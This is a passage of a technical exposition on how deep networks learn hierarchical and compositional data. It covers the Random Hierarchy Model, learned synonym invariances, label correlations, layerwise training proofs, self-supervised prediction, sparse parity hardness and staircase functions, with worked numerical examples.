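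A flat learner that knew the synonyms on some of the levels could do the replacements itself and memorise what was left. The earlier formula for unseen strings gives the number of random examples it would need for 10% error.

| Levels whose synonyms the learner knows | Distinct inputs left | Random examples for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16,777,216 | 36 million |
| lowest | 4,096 | 8,900 |
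| lowest two | 64 | 140 |
| all three | 8 | 17 |

In the last row, the learner needs only one example of each class to label every string. It only has to learn which name goes with which group of strings, and there are 8! ways to assign the names, or 10.6 nats. The whole task contains 339.8 nats, so about 97% of what there is to learn is which tuples are synonyms.

The saving depends on the size of a string's orbit, the set of strings that such exchanges can turn it into, rather than on the size of the whole group of exchanges. On the lowest level alone there are (8!)^32 ways to reshuffle synonyms, a number with 148 digits, but each string has only 4,096 equivalents (itself included), so knowing that level saves a factor of 4,096.

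Deep networks learned this task from about 4,096 strings. A flat learner would need more than that even if it already knew the lowest level, which suggests that the networks had learned synonyms on more than one level.

### Parts that move

Photographs have both synonyms and shifts, since an eye can vary in form and can also sit a little further to the left. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, added shifts to the Random Hierarchy Model by putting blanks between the symbols. At every level, each symbol sits somewhere in a block of z + 1 cells, and the other z cells are blank. A blank on one level produces only blanks on the level below. This lengthens the input to d = (k(z + 1))^l cells, of which k^l hold symbols.

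With one blank per symbol (z = 1), an input in the running example has eight digits in 64 cells. The rules place two capitals, four letters and eight digits, each in either of two cells. Every string of eight digits therefore has 2^14 = 16,384 layouts with the same label, and the number of possible inputs rises from 16.8 million to 2.7 × 10^11.

Tomasini and Wyart compared two kinds of network whose layers matched the blocks. One was convolutional and shared its weights across blocks, while the other, a locally connected network, had to learn separate detectors for each block. Leaving out constants, the number of examples needed for 10% error was about

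k^(l/2) × (z + 1)^l × n_c × m^l

without weight sharing, and

(z + 1)^2 × n_c × m^l

with it. For the running example with z = 1, these come to about 93,000 and 16,000.

Without weight sharing, the network needs (z + 1)^l times as much data, or eight times here, because each connection to the input receives a single cell, which holds a symbol in only one of every (z + 1)^l examples. Shared detectors are applied to many blocks of each example, so they receive symbols more often. Tomasini and Wyart have no explanation for why the factor with weight sharing should be exactly (z + 1)^2, and their experiments had only two or three levels. With two levels, the blanks increase the data needed by the same factor in both networks, so only the three-level results show a difference between the powers.

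Adding blanks makes a given task harder, but among inputs of the same length, those with more blanks are easier to learn. A 64-cell input without blanks would have six levels. By the formula for locally connected networks, learning it would take about 180 times as many examples as learning a 64-cell input with three levels and one blank per symbol, because it has far more structure.

Tomasini and Wyart tested what the networks had learned by replacing an input's lowest-level pairs with synonyms in the same positions. They measured how much the network's internal state changed, as a fraction of the difference between its states for two unrelated inputs. A network that had fully learned the synonyms would score zero. They then repeated the measurement, moving the symbols to other permitted cells instead of replacing them. As the number of training examples rose, both scores fell at the same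 point as the test error, across different vocabularies, depths and numbers of blanks. They chose the thresholds for these drops after looking at the curves, so the meaningful result is that the numbers of examples needed for the three drops grow together, not that they match exactly. Standard image networks and fully connected ones showed the same pattern.

Networks learn the two invariances together, they argue, because every version of a hidden symbol has the same statistical link with the class, whichever synonym it uses and wherever its parts sit. Training that groups inputs by this link therefore groups all the versions at once. This may explain why, among networks trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10, those that react less to small deformations of the image make fewer errors, and why networks become less sensitive to deformations as they receive more data. On this account, tolerance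 to deformation is a sign that a network has learned the hierarchy.

### Invariance inside a composition

Composition preserves exact symmetries. If turning a network's input turns its output by the same angle, this stays true however many times the output is fed back in. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) measured the effect on networks that predict the next state of a system from the current one. It compared turning the state before predicting with turning the prediction afterwards. With the symmetry built in, the difference between the two results stayed around the computer's rounding error. In an ordinary network it grew from 2.3% after one step to 37% after 16. An approximate symmetry that looks adequate in one layer can therefore be poor after many.

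A composition can also discard variables on the way to the answer. Hammond (2026), in *Geometric Stability and Sample Complexity for Compositional Function Priors*, considers functions that reduce d inputs to r numbers and then apply a smooth function to those r numbers. The reduction is a linear map plus a correction of size c. For one such function, Hammond's bound on the squared error is, apart from constants,

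(r × d × ln P)/P + P^(−2β/(2β+r)) + c^(2d/(2γ+d)) × P^(−2γ/(2γ+d)),

where β and γ are the smoothness of the final function and of the correction. The terms are the costs of learning the linear map, the function of r numbers, and the correction. Only the correction has d in the exponent of P, and its term disappears as c goes to zero.

Whether c is small depends on the shape of the data. Hammond supposes that the inputs lie close to an r-dimensional curved surface and that the label depends only on the nearest point of the surface. Moving an input perpendicular to the surface then leaves its label unchanged. The direction of this invariance varies from place to place, so no single list of transformations captures it. The composition first removes the irrelevant direction and then computes the label. The required correction grows in proportion to the curvature, and on a flat surface a linear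 map is enough.

Suppose the inputs form a thin ring and the label is the distance around it, so points on the same spoke share a label. A linear map groups points along parallel lines, but the spokes aren't parallel, so some lines must contain points with different labels. Hammond proves that, for data along an arc of such a ring, the error of a model built on a linear map stays above a fixed positive level however much data it gets, unless the permitted correction grows with the curvature. A model based on the angle learns at the fast one-dimensional rate.

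The theory shows how an invariance can lower the dimension within a composition, but two things limit what it implies for networks. The correction must have more than d/2 bounded derivatives, which means more than 25 for 50 inputs. The learner in the proof also picks the best candidate from an enormous finite list, which Hammond calls "a device of proof rather than an algorithm".

### Supplied or learned

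A designer who knows a symmetry can build it into the network or use data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples. The evidence on which works better is mixed. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers on a task about interacting rigid bodies. Those with built-in symmetry used the data more efficiently, but augmentation could close the gap given enough passes through the data. Built-in symmetry still did better at every computing budget tested. On a standard set of molecules, *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) reports that error fell faster with additional data when the symmetry was built in, although augmentation sometimes did better when data were scarce. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a renewed trend towards relaxing or dropping built-in symmetry, especially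 in work on molecules.

The exact factor |G| has been hard to confirm in networks. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) trained small networks to label points in a ring according to a pattern of n petals, so a turn of 1/n of a circle left every label unchanged. A network with this symmetry built in should need n times fewer examples than a plain one. The measured saving grew as n^1.28, but the more cautious of two uncertainty ranges for the exponent ran from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with more closely spaced training-set sizes gave an exponent of −0.82. The clearest result was that a network with the wrong symmetry, which averaged its answers over turns of 0.7 times the correct angle, needed more examples than the plain network.

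Adly also found that augmentation exactly matched built-in symmetry when the network averaged its answers over all the rotated copies in both training and testing. The two procedures then do the same arithmetic, so this comparison doesn't show that a network can learn a symmetry from examples. Someone still has to know the symmetry to augment the data with it.

Nobody can supply synonyms in either way without already knowing the rules. The sparse model gives a rough idea of how much of the saving comes from invariances that the network learns. In the running example with one blank per symbol, the locally connected network reduces the requirement from 2.7 × 10^11 possible inputs to 93,000, without being told which tuples are synonyms or which layouts are equivalent. If the constants in the two formulas are similar, weight sharing reduces it about sixfold more, to 16,000. Most of the saving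 therefore comes from learned invariances.

The designers did match the layers of both networks to the blocks of the task. A network's architecture can determine whether it learns an invariance at all. Petrini found that shallow fully connected networks learn to ignore irrelevant linear directions in the input, but can do badly when the label is invariant to rotations or smooth deformations. In those cases, methods that don't learn features may do better.

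Researchers can measure how a network reacts to deformations of a photograph, but Tomasini and Wyart point out that no procedure exists for exchanging a photograph's synonyms at a chosen level. They suggest using image generators to change small features while keeping the large ones. Until someone does this, the evidence that networks learn synonyms and deformations together comes from artificial tasks.

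## Whether a network can find lower levels from top-level labels

Tomasini and Wyart's networks learned which pairs of symbols were synonyms, although they were trained only on the class of each whole input. Compositional structure alone cannot explain this, since ciphers have it too. Hierarchical tasks must have some further property that lets a learner infer symbols several levels below the label.

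### Family trees

*Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models* (Mossel, 2016) uses a model of layered data from evolutionary biology. An ancestral species has a string of letters, like a stretch of DNA. Each child species copies each letter from its parent with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a random one, and this repeats over many generations. A label such as "mammal" or "dog" applies to one species and all its descendants. The learner sees the strings of all the species at the tips of the tree, with labels for a few of them, and must label the rest.

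Mossel studies a "shallow" learner, which knows the labelled strings only through tallies, such as the number of dogs with an A in the seventh position. Suppose every species has two descendants that copy each letter with probability 0.6. Mossel proves that in a deep tree the tallies don't help when the number of descendants times the square of the copying probability is below one. Here that product is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, so the shallow learner does essentially no better than guessing. An efficient algorithm that compares whole strings can still rebuild the family tree if the alphabet is large enough and the number of descendants times the copying probability is above one, as it is here (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). It can then pass each label to every species on the same branch.

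Some layered data therefore require a method that combines many parts of the input. But the successful algorithm is not a neural network, and Ren and colleagues note that Mossel left open how the algorithm relates to training by gradient descent.

### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta and colleagues generate the inputs of their Random Hierarchy Model from the top down. A program picks one of the n_c classes at random, then one of the m tuples that can produce it, then one of the m tuples for each symbol in that tuple, and so on for l rounds. The learner receives only the final string and its class, without the intermediate symbols.

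Before generating any inputs, the program draws the rules at random from all the sets in which every symbol has exactly m tuples and no two symbols share a tuple. Each level has v^k possible tuples to divide among v symbols, so m can be at most v^(k−1).

The running example has k = 2, l = 3 and v = m = n_c = 8, so m is at this limit. With m = 4, half the pairs on each level would be illegal. After picking the class, the program would choose among four options seven times (once for the class, twice for the capitals and four times for the letters), so only 8 × 4^7 = 131,072 strings would remain.

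Three common explanations of how learners avoid the curse of dimensionality do not apply to the running example. Its inputs fill the whole space, so they do not lie on a low-dimensional surface. Changing one digit usually changes the class, so the answer is not smooth. The class depends on all eight digits, not just on a few combinations of them. A network that learns this task from few examples must therefore be using the hierarchy.

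### What the experiments found

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with l + 1 layers, whose detectors read k neighbouring symbols at a time without overlap. In the running example, the first layer would read the four pairs that matter. They drew the training strings at random without repeats and recorded the smallest training set that brought the test error below a tenth of the error from random guessing. With eight classes, guessing is wrong 87.5% of the time, so the target is 8.75%.

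Across tasks with roughly two to four levels and various vocabularies, the number of examples needed followed n_c × m^l closely and did not depend on v. The 4,096 for the running example is a scaling estimate, so the true threshold could differ by a modest factor.

Fully connected networks, which have no built-in grouping of the input, needed about 2^l times as many strings as networks wired to match the tree, or about 33,000 for the running example. Adding more layers than the task required made little difference. These results bear on the view that designers must build structure into a network. Matching the wiring to the tree saved a factor of about eight, but networks without it would still need only one string in 512, so most of the saving came from training.

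Networks with a single hidden layer needed a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs just to reduce the error to 70% of the guessing rate. Cagnetta and colleagues varied the vocabulary size v but kept the input at four symbols, so the total number of inputs grew as v^4 and the number of examples the deep networks needed grew as v^3. The much larger gap expected for long inputs is an extrapolation from this experiment.

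Depth did not help unless the network could change its features. In what researchers call the lazy regime, a network is extremely wide and its starting weights have a certain scale, so its features hardly change during training. It then behaves like the linear approximation that Boopathy and colleagues used in their theory of modules. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated how lazy convolutional networks behave on two-level tasks when their wiring matches the tree. The lazy networks did about as well as ordinary ones on small training sets. With more examples, the ordinary networks' error dropped towards zero, but the lazy networks still made errors when the training set contained nearly every string.

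### Swapping synonyms inside a network

To find out what the successful networks had learned, Cagnetta and colleagues measured each layer's sensitivity to synonyms, a measure Tomasini and Wyart later adapted for parts that change position. The sensitivity is zero if swapping synonyms leaves the layer's response unchanged, and one if the swap changes the response as much as a completely new input would.

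They made these measurements on the running example, for every layer and every level of synonyms. Sensitivity started high and fell steeply as the training set grew, and the test error fell with it. The network ignored swaps of digit pairs from the second layer upwards and swaps of letter pairs from the third layer upwards, so each layer had removed one more level of detail. This is abstraction in the sense used here, and the network learned it from training data that contained no letters or capitals.

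Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of its two digits, and it has too few weights to make that sum the same for all eight synonyms of every letter. Its 16 weights would have to satisfy 8 × 7 = 56 equations.

The sensitivity curves for tasks of different sizes fell at different points, but they lined up when Cagnetta and colleagues divided the number of examples by n_c × m^l. The same formula therefore gives the number of examples needed to learn the synonyms and to solve the task. This is consistent with the networks solving the task by learning the synonyms, but doesn't prove it.

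### Where n_c × m^l comes from

The law follows from counting how often each pair of first two digits occurs with each class in the training strings. The running example has 64 pairs and eight classes. If a pair gave no information about the class, each class would account for 12.5% of the strings that begin with that pair.

A pair does give some information about the label, because of chance imbalances in the random tables. The pair 3 5 makes c. Of the eight entries in the middle table that begin with c, perhaps three lead to G and none to A. Of the eight entries in the top table that begin with G, perhaps three lead to class 4. Strings that begin with 3 5 are then somewhat more common in class 4 than in the other classes. This statistical link between one low-level part and the final label is called a label correlation.

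The pair 1 6 also makes c, and the class depends on the pair only through the letter, so 1 6 has exactly the same link with each class as any other pair that makes c. Pairs that make different letters almost always have different links. A learner with exact counts of how often each pair appears with each class could therefore sort the 64 pairs into eight groups of synonyms without knowing what the groups were for.

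The size of these links is the signal. A class can lead to a pair in a given position by m^l routes, since the program chooses one of m tuples at each of the l levels. Those routes are spread over m × v possible pairs, so on average each pair receives m^l/(mv) of them, which is 512/64 = 8 here. A random count of this size varies by about its square root, so the typical difference between pairs, as a fraction of the average, is

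(m^l/(mv))^(−1/2).

For the running example this is 1/√8, or 35%, so a typical class share is about 4.4 percentage points above or below 12.5%. The formula is for large vocabularies, but an exact calculation for tables of this size gives 29%, or 3.7 points.

The learner does not have perfect tallies. Among P training strings, a particular pair occurs with a particular class about P/(n_c × m × v) times, or P/512 here. This count also has a random error of about its square root, so the sampling error as a fraction of the average is

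(P/(n_c × m × v))^(−1/2).

With 512 strings, each combination of pair and class turns up once on average, and the sampling error is 100%, which swamps a difference of 35%. With 4,096 strings each combination turns up eight times, and the sampling error is 35% as well. In general the two are equal when m^l/(mv) = P/(n_c × m × v), which gives

P = n_c × m^l.

The vocabulary size cancels out because two effects balance exactly. In a larger vocabulary, each pair receives fewer routes and so is more strongly linked to particular classes, but it also appears less often in the data.

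The higher levels take fewer examples to learn. Once a learner can replace digits with letters, a pair of letters is one step closer to the class, and the same calculation gives 8 × 8^2 = 512 examples. A training set large enough for the lowest level is therefore also large enough for the others, which would explain why the networks became insensitive to all three levels of synonyms at the same point.

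Pooling the four positions in the string does not reduce the number of examples needed. A pair's links with the classes differ from one position to the next, so averaging over the four positions halves the signal as well as the sampling error.

A better use of the tallies is to compare pairs on all eight classes at once. Cagnetta and colleagues show that an algorithm that explicitly clusters the pairs this way needs only about √n_c × m^l examples, or 1,450 in the running example. They tested a procedure that alternated single training steps with clustering, and it had the predicted advantage. They leave open whether ordinary training can match it. It may sometimes do so, because Chang and colleagues measured an exponent of 2.43 for GPT-2 on their task with two halves, close to the clustering estimate of 2.5 and below the standard estimate of 3. The training conditions were different, though,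 so the comparison is only suggestive.

### From a tally to a network's weights

Cagnetta and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case, one step of gradient descent has the same effect as tallying explicitly. Their network has one hidden layer and takes only the first pair of digits as input, with a separate input unit for each of the 64 possible pairs. The weights into the hidden layer all start equal, and the output weights are random and stay fixed. The network is so wide that the random output weights cancel at the start, and the network therefore gives every class the same probability.

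One training step then changes the weights for each pair according to how much more or less often that pair occurred with each class than an even spread would predict. The pair's new weights are in effect its row of the tally, mixed by the random output weights. With enough data, synonyms have the same row and therefore the same weights, so the hidden layer responds to them identically. With too little data, sampling error makes their rows differ, so the layer responds to them differently. When the researchers trained such networks, sensitivity to synonyms was close to one with far fewer than n_c × m^l examples and close to zero with far more.

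This explains how training can get started on the lowest level, but it does not cover training a whole deep network, in which all the layers change together.

### Removing the label correlations

If networks learn the hierarchy through these accidental links, they should fail without them. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this by choosing rules that spread every tuple evenly over the classes, at every position and on every level. For example, in a table that adds two digits and subtracts eight from any total of eight or more, each first digit leads to each result exactly once, so knowing one digit gives no information about the result.

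Deep convolutional networks, again with the wiring matched to the tree, learned almost nothing on these tasks. When each level had more than two symbols, their test error stayed close to chance even when they trained on more than 90% of all possible strings. Parity is the smallest task of this kind, with two symbols, two synonyms and two classes.

This is the strongest evidence for the explanation by label correlation. The tasks had the same tree, the same number of table entries and the same number of synonyms as before, so neither depth nor a small set of rules can explain why the original tasks were learnable. But the training runs were scheduled for only about 100 passes through the data and stopped when the training error was nearly zero. The looped networks of Kohli and colleagues generalised only after about 10,000 passes, so networks might still learn the control tasks with much longer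 training.

### A proof for layerwise training

In January 2026 Ren and colleagues proved that gradient descent can learn these hierarchies from about m^l examples. Their network has one layer for each level, and the layers are trained one at a time from the bottom up. In the running example, the first layer would be trained, without the layers above it, to predict the class from only the first pair of digits. It cannot do this well, and the best it can do is output the eight class shares from the tally for each pair. But synonyms have the same list of shares, so the list can stand in for the letter.

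A fixed random transformation then keeps nearly identical lists together and makes clearly different ones almost perpendicular, so that the next layer can treat them as distinct symbols. The second layer is trained to predict the class again, this time from the lists for the first pair of letters, and each later layer repeats the process one level up. The same weights apply at every position, so what a layer learns from the first pair also applies to the rest of the string. Each layer is trained by ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum while penalising large weights. It has one best solution, which gradient descent reliably finds.

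The proof relies on three conditions, which Ren and colleagues offer as a general recipe for reducing the training of a deep network to the training of its layers:

- The label is correlated with the low-level parts. Otherwise the bottom layer has nothing to learn before the others have learned something.
- The signal that reaches a layer is clean, meaning that a layer fitted to the label does not pick up errors about the higher levels that later layers cannot undo. Here this holds because, once the letter is known, the choice among its synonyms gives no further information about the class.
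- The features are weakly identifiable. Two pairs that make different letters must have lists that differ by at least about m^(−l/2), so that enough data will tell them apart.

Ren and colleagues claim only that these conditions are sufficient. They cite earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li on networks where the signal is not clean, so training one layer at a time fails and the upper layers have to correct the lower ones.

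Errors in one layer carry into the input of the next, which could have made the proof fail for deep hierarchies. Ren and colleagues show that making one layer more accurate requires only slightly more accuracy from the layer below. The number of examples needed also shrinks by a factor of m with each level up, so the total is not much more than the bottom layer needs.

The theorem shows how the number of examples grows, but its bound is too large to be useful for a task as small as the running example. Besides m^l, the bound contains the factors v², m², k, l and a squared logarithm. With all the unspecified constants set to one, it is hundreds of millions of examples, but the running example has fewer than 17 million possible strings. The extra factors become unimportant only when the input is very long and v, m and k grow no faster than the logarithm of its length. In that case, Ren and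 colleagues also prove that randomly drawn rules satisfy the theorem's conditions with high probability.

The training method also differs from ordinary practice, where all the layers learn at once. The designer has to know the branching factor k to cut the input into the right groups, and Ren and colleagues leave the case of an unknown tree for later work. Daniely proved a related result for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the one before. The architecture and training method in that result do not require knowing the hierarchy, but the argument uses labels for simpler features such as wheels and windows.

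Ren and colleagues proved half of what Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured. The other half is that shallow networks need about m^(k^l) examples, which is 16.8 million in the running example. The two-level experiments and a heuristic argument support it, but nobody has proved it for gradient descent. The evidence that depth is necessary here is therefore weaker than the evidence that it is sufficient.

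### Learning without class labels

Most of the data that large models train on has no class labels. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is already in the text. Synonyms can still be identified from such data, because tuples that stand for the same hidden symbol appear in the same contexts. This requires a grammar that forbids some tuples, and the grammar in the running example forbids none.

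Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, studied this case by hiding the last symbol of each string and training networks to predict it. Two symbols in the same tuple have a strong statistical link because one parent produced both. The link weakens each time the closest common ancestor moves up a level. In a limited training set, sampling error hides the weaker links, so the network can use only symbols within a certain distance of the hidden one, and this distance grows with the amount of data. Cagnetta and Wyart calculated that links through a common ancestor on level j become detectable at about v × m^(2j−1) examples.

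Transformers were trained to predict hidden tokens in a three-level grammar with 32 symbols and eight synonyms. The formula puts the three thresholds at roughly 250, 16,000 and one million examples, and the test error fell in steps near them. The networks' internal states also became insensitive to synonyms one level at a time, starting with the lowest. When trained on class labels instead, the networks learned all the levels together. This is because a class label enters the tree at the top, furthest from the lowest rules, so the hardest level comes first and delays the rest. A hidden token enters at the bottom, which makes the lowest rules the easiest to learn and the top ones the hardest.

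In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) found a similar order in diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from damaged examples and then create new ones by starting from pure noise. They generated 1,024 strings from each trained model and checked how many obeyed the rules on each level. Models trained on a moderate amount of data produced strings whose small parts were correct but did not fit together. Learning the rules on level j took about m^(j+1) examples, and learning the whole grammar took about m^(l+1), or v × m^(l+1) with the vocabulary included. This grows more slowly than Cagnetta and Wyart's estimate because a network that has learned the lower levels can detect links between the hidden token and the symbols it has already reconstructed, and these links are stronger than those between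 raw tokens.

Korchinski and colleagues estimate how many examples are needed by counting the unlearned rules between a tuple and what the network is predicting. Each of these rules mixes m synonyms together and so multiplies the number of examples by m. When the target is always a raw token, the path to it gets longer with every level. They therefore propose that the network predict its own hidden symbols once it has learned them. The path is then three rules long at every level, and the whole hierarchy below the top takes about v × m^3 examples to learn, whatever its depth.

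They proved this for a clustering algorithm, up to logarithmic factors and under assumptions about how evenly the rules spread the symbols. They also confirmed the m^3 growth in a neural network built for the purpose and in data2vec, a published method in which a network predicts the internal states of a slowly updated copy of itself. A network of the same size that predicted tokens followed the steeper law. The table compares the formulas, without constants and logarithms, for a grammar with k = 2, v = n_c = 16 and m = 4.

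| Levels, l | Input size, d | Possible inputs | Predicting the class, n_c × m^l | Predicting tokens, v × m^(l+1) | Predicting hidden symbols, v × m^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1.7 × 10^10 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.4 × 10^39 | 65,536 | 262,144 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 256 | 5.4 × 10^154 | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 | 1,024 |

The two methods without labels still cannot identify the classes, because nothing in the strings shows which top-level tuples belong to the same class. Learning that takes on the order of v × m additional labelled examples, or 64 here. Even so, the last column shows an important limit of the n_c × m^l law. The law describes how many examples networks need when they learn from class labels in the usual way, but a different training signal can almost remove the dependence on depth.

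### Photographs and text

Cagnetta and colleagues used their formula to estimate how many examples CIFAR-10 should require. With ten classes, and assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, the estimate ranges from 10 × 5^3 = 1,250 to 10 × 15^3 = 33,750 photographs. They judged this comparable to the learning curve of a standard image network trained on subsets of CIFAR-10.

The agreement is weak evidence. The top of the estimated range is 27 times the bottom, and the researchers chose the number of levels and synonyms because they seemed reasonable, without measurements to support them. With two levels the same formula gives 250 to 2,250 photographs, and with four it gives 6,250 to about 500,000, ten times the size of the training set. The calculation shows that a hierarchy with modest numbers of levels and synonyms could account for how learnable CIFAR-10 is, but it could not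 easily have shown the opposite.

Cagnetta and Wyart ran a more demanding test on text, in which they measured one quantity and used it to predict another. In a selection of Shakespeare's lines, they found that the statistical link between two characters weakens with their distance t roughly as t^(−1.4). Sampling error shrinks with the number of examples P as P^(−1/2), so the number needed to detect links at distance t should grow as t^2.8. They then trained transformers that could see only the last t characters. The amount of data at which each one stopped improving grew with t as predicted, so using twice the context takes about seven times the data. Wikipedia articles gave a similar result. This supports the part of the theory that compares signal with sampling error. It does not show that the text has levels and synonyms like those in the model, since any source with links that weaken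 in this way would pass the same test.

Favero and colleagues studied the order in which diffusion models learn from real data. A model trained on web text produced incoherent strings of words after 10^8 tokens and plausible short phrases after 10^9. After 10^10, its sentences were mostly grammatical but still not fully coherent. For images, they used the layers of a separate, pretrained network to compare generated images with real ones. The generated images matched real ones first in the early layers, which respond to local detail, and later in the deeper layers. Both results fit learning from the bottom up, but neither measures how many examples each level requires.

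Real data also break most of the model's simplifying assumptions. Every string in the model has the same tree, but sentences differ in shape. All the synonyms of a feature are equally common, and each tuple has only one possible parent, whereas a word like "bank" can have two meanings. The model also has no recursive rules, which would allow a clause inside a clause, and its rules ignore context. Cagnetta and Wyart attribute the sharp steps in their learning curves to these assumptions, so smoother progress on real text would not by itself count against the theory. Korchinski and colleagues cite 2026 work by Jack Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart that extends the calculations to trees of varying shape, and list recursive and context-dependent rules as the next steps.

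Correlation between parts and labels, the property that matters most, is easy to find in photographs. Wheels are more common in pictures of cars than in pictures of birds, and a network can learn that wheels are useful long before it learns a complete rule for cars. The same mechanism can mislead a network, as when a guitar led one to mistake a monkey for a human. In the Random Hierarchy Model, a label correlation always leads to a real rule, because the parts that share a correlation are true synonyms. In photographs, a correlation can also reflect where and how people took the pictures, and counting examples does not distinguish the two cases.

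## When the lower levels give no signal, and what teaching the steps changes

Networks that learn hidden levels from class labels start from correlations with the label, and those that Cagnetta and colleagues trained without such correlations learned almost nothing. Parity is the purest example of a task without them. In the version researchers usually study, only some of the bits matter, and the learner has to find out which. For example, each input might be a string of 100 bits, ten of them relevant, and the label indicates whether an odd or even number of those ten are 1.

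### Plenty of information and no hints

There are about 1.73 × 10^13 ways to choose ten bits from 100. The log2 of that number is 43.98, and a yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit of information, so a learner needs at least 44 examples. It needs few more than that, because any two different sets give the same label on exactly half of all strings. Each random example therefore rules out any given wrong set with probability one half. After 49 random examples, the chance that any wrong set still fits them all is about 3%.

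The learner still has to find the set that fits. A set with nine of the right bits and one wrong one agrees with the labels half the time, as often as a set with no right bits, so the learner can't tell when it is getting close. A computer testing a billion sets a second could try them all in about five hours. With 20 relevant bits among 200, the minimum number of labels rises only from 44 to 91, but the search would take about 50 billion years.

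Gradient descent does no better, because it uses examples only through averages. Write each bit and each label as +1 or −1, and suppose training minimises the squared error. The change in a weight is then proportional to the average, over the examples, of

(output − label) × g,

where g is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The label enters only through the average of label × g, which is the correlation between the label and g.

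Different parities are uncorrelated, so by a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations between g and all 1.73 × 10^13 candidates add up to at most the average of g². If that average is 1, a typical correlation is at most 2.4 × 10^−7. The sampling error in an average over P examples is about P^(−1/2), which exceeds the signal in one weight until P is around 1.7 × 10^13.

Theorists call a learner that sees only approximate averages over the data a statistical query learner. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), such a learner can do little better on parity than try all the candidate sets of relevant bits. A network with many weights takes many averages at once, which helps a little. For b relevant bits among d, *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) gives a minimum on the order of d^(b−1) examples for methods that rely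 on correlations, and shows that a version of gradient descent can match it. With three relevant bits among 100, that is on the order of 10,000 examples, although 18 labels could carry enough information to identify the three bits.

### Adding examples together

Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, avoids this limit. Each position gets an unknown that is 1 if the bit is relevant and 0 if not. Each example is then an equation in which the unknowns at the positions holding a 1 add up to the label, counting 2 as 0. Adding two of these equations gives another valid equation. If 1100 has label 1 and 0110 has label 0, adding them position by position gives 1010, whose label must be 1 + 0 = 1 even if the learner has never seen that string. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* describes this as the standard way to learn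 parity.

About 102 random examples are enough on average to determine all 100 unknowns, and the arithmetic takes on the order of 100³, or a million, elementary steps. The method needs about twice as many examples as the exhaustive search because it doesn't use the fact that only ten bits matter, but it avoids the search.

Elimination works because it combines examples with one another, whereas a gradient step processes each example separately and averages the results. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) makes this distinction and proves that a method working from slightly imprecise gradients cannot find a random parity within a certain polynomial number of steps. The proof lets an adversary choose the errors in the gradients, so it doesn't cover every kind of imprecision. The obstacle applies to ordinary networks trained in the ordinary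 way, but gradient descent can learn parity with accurate enough gradients and a network designed for the purpose, as *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* notes.

Elimination also works poorly when labels are noisy. On 100 bits, it typically adds up about 50 labels. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the sum of j labels is wrong with probability 1/2 − (1/2)^(j+1), which is already 49.95% for ten labels. Each noisy label still carries about 0.19 bits of information, so the minimum number of examples rises only to about 230. But researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn a parity of a few relevant bits from noisy labels.

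The number of examples a task requires also depends on the learner's memory. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), a survey, describes a theorem by Ran Raz about parities in which any subset of the d bits may be relevant. A learner with less than d²/25 bits of memory needs at least 2^(d/25) examples. When d is 1,000, a learner with less than 5 kilobytes of memory needs at least a trillion examples, while one that can store the examples as equations and solve them needs about a thousand.

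### Staircases

Parity is hard for gradient descent because nothing short of the full answer is any use. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied what happens when partial answers do count. With bits written as +1 and −1, the parity of several bits is their product, so they considered targets such as

x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3.

The term x1 correlates with the target by itself, so a learner can find it first. It can then search the products of x1 with one more bit to find x1x2, and extend that to x1x2x3 in the same way. Each term after x1 adds one bit to another term in the target.

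To learn a ten-step staircase among 30 bits, a learner has to consider 30 candidates for the first step, 29 for the second, and so on, or 255 in all. Without the lower steps, there are about 30 million possible sets of ten bits to choose from. Abbe and colleagues trained the same five-layer network on a ten-step staircase and on a single product of ten bits. It learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of length, but made no progress on the product.

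They also proved a general theorem about targets with the staircase property. A target has this property if every term with two or more bits contains another term of the target with exactly one bit fewer, and if no coefficient is very small or very large. A network with random, sparse connections, trained one layer at a time, learns any such target. The training time and the number of examples needed are both polynomial in the number of bits and terms. The connections don't have to be designed for the target.

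The definition was too strict, since it excluded x1 + x2 + x1x2x3, where the last term adds only x3 to bits the learner has already found. In 2022 Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adsera and Theodor Misiakiewicz introduced the merged staircase property, which allows such targets, and showed that it is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks to learn functions of a few bits. Leap complexity, introduced in 2023, replaced this yes-or-no condition with the largest number of new bits that a learner must find at once. The target x1 + x1x2x3x4 has a leap of three, and a single parity of ten bits has a leap of ten. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* reports that learning from correlations takes at least on the order of d^(leap − 1) examples. Adding one bit to the largest leap therefore multiplies this minimum by d, regardless of how many smaller steps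 the target has.

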